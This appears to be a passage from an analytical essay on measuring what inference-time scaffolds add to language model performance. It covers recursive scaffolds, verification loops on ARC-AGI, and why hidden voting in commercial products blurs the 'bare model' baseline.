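The single call is a weak control on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents exceeded GPT-5's 272,000-token input limit. Once the documents were in a file, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better on this benchmark than the recursive scaffold. On both BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, the scaffold did nearly as well without sub-calls, so most of its gain came from letting the model explore the text with code.

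The two OOLONG tests are more informative because their inputs fit into GPT-5's context. On OOLONG, the scaffold without sub-calls scored below the single call, and adding sub-calls raised its score by 20 points. The version with sub-calls led the single call by 12 points, but this was measured on only 50 tasks and is about 1.2 standard errors. It also cost 43 cents per task, compared with 14 for the single call. The comparison doesn't include a vote over three single calls, which would have cost about the same as the scaffold.

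A single call scored almost nothing on OOLONG-Pairs, so a vote could hardly explain the result. Code explains much of it, since the score reached 43.9 without any sub-calls. Allowing three levels of recursion raised the score to 76.0, although the benchmark has only 20 questions.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reran the method with two newer models, using 20 samples per condition and inputs of at most about 65,000 tokens:

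| Test and model | Single call | One level of recursion | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Finding one item in a long text, Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Finding one item in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |

Kimi handled these shorter inputs well by itself, and the scaffold lowered its score by about two standard errors. DeepSeek's score rose from zero to 42.1 with the scaffold, but the gain may reflect better formatting as much as better reasoning. According to Wang's debugging notes, DeepSeek had found the answers without the scaffold but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

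The scaffold also introduced format errors. Kimi sometimes returned Python code for printing the answer instead of the answer. All of Kimi's runs in the scaffold failed until Wang changed the code, because the software could not read replies that contained the model's thinking. Recursion was slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find one item with a single call, 89 seconds with one level of recursion and 345 with two.

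Developers can also train a model to use this scaffold. Zhang and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model in the recursive scaffold, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) studies models that learn to open a separate context for a sub-problem, solve it there and return only the answer. These models decide how to split the task, but the surrounding software still determines which text they see at each step.

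### Checks from outside the model

In mathematics, scaffolds may also help by checking solutions. In a solve-and-verify pipeline, one call writes a solution, another looks for errors, and the solver tries again with the criticism in its prompt. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that some automatically designed scaffolds beat a five-sample vote of the same model on very hard mathematics, but the costs differed and the result doesn't isolate the effect of verification.

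Refinement loops suit ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, for a similar reason. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs, and the task is to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A model can write the rule as a program, and the scaffold can run that program on the examples and send back any mismatches. This information comes from outside the model, so longer reasoning alone can't fully replace it. A program that fits the examples may still implement the wrong rule.

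Comparing such a loop with a single attempt exaggerates what refinement contributes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a first program fits the examples 20% of the time and each later repair succeeds 30% of the time. Over five attempts, the loop would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7⁴, or 81%. Generating five independent programs and using the same check to find one that fits would succeed 67% of the time. The loop is 61 points ahead of a single attempt, but only 14 of those points come from the feedback. A fair control therefore needs the same number of attempts and the same checker.

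### Where the bare model ends

All these comparisons need a baseline without a scaffold, and that baseline is becoming harder to define. A recursive language model takes in text and returns text like an ordinary model, so a user can't tell from the reply that it ran code and made further model calls. Some commercial products run several samples in parallel and select or combine them before replying, so a "bare model" score for such a product already includes a scaffold.

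Nori and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with o1-preview. OpenAI's interface reported how many reasoning tokens the model had used but hid the text, and it offered few sampling settings, so the researchers could not describe what the model had done with those tokens.

An outsider can't tell from a token count whether a product wrote one long chain or voted over several shorter ones. Suppose a product uses 40,000 reasoning tokens per question and answers 84% of two-option questions correctly. It could have written a single 40,000-token chain, or taken a majority vote over five independent 8,000-token chains from a model that is right 70% of the time, which would give 83.7%. Response time can help distinguish the two, because five parallel chains can finish in a fifth of the time, but an outsider rarely knows how fast the hardware generates text.

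Adding another round of voting from outside isn't a reliable test either. It may help little because the product already votes, or because the model makes the same mistake every time.

An outside evaluator can measure the product's accuracy, cost and response time at each reasoning setting, and how much an additional scaffold improves the results. The evaluator needs the developer's help, such as access with selection turned off, to determine how much of the product's own score comes from the weights and how much from the hidden selection. If the weights are open, the evaluator can run single samples directly.

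Anand and colleagues go further and argue that reasoning in language models is a family of "scaffolded behaviors" rather than a single ability. There may therefore be no boundary between the scaffold and the ability, even with full access.

The division matters more for some decisions than others. Someone who misuses a product also gets its hidden scaffold, so the combined score is the relevant one. Someone who steals the weights doesn't automatically get the selection software, but may be able to rebuild it. In a comparison of two models, a hidden vote in only one can make that model look better than it is. A hidden vote can also make scaffolds added later look less useful, because the baseline already includes part of the gain.
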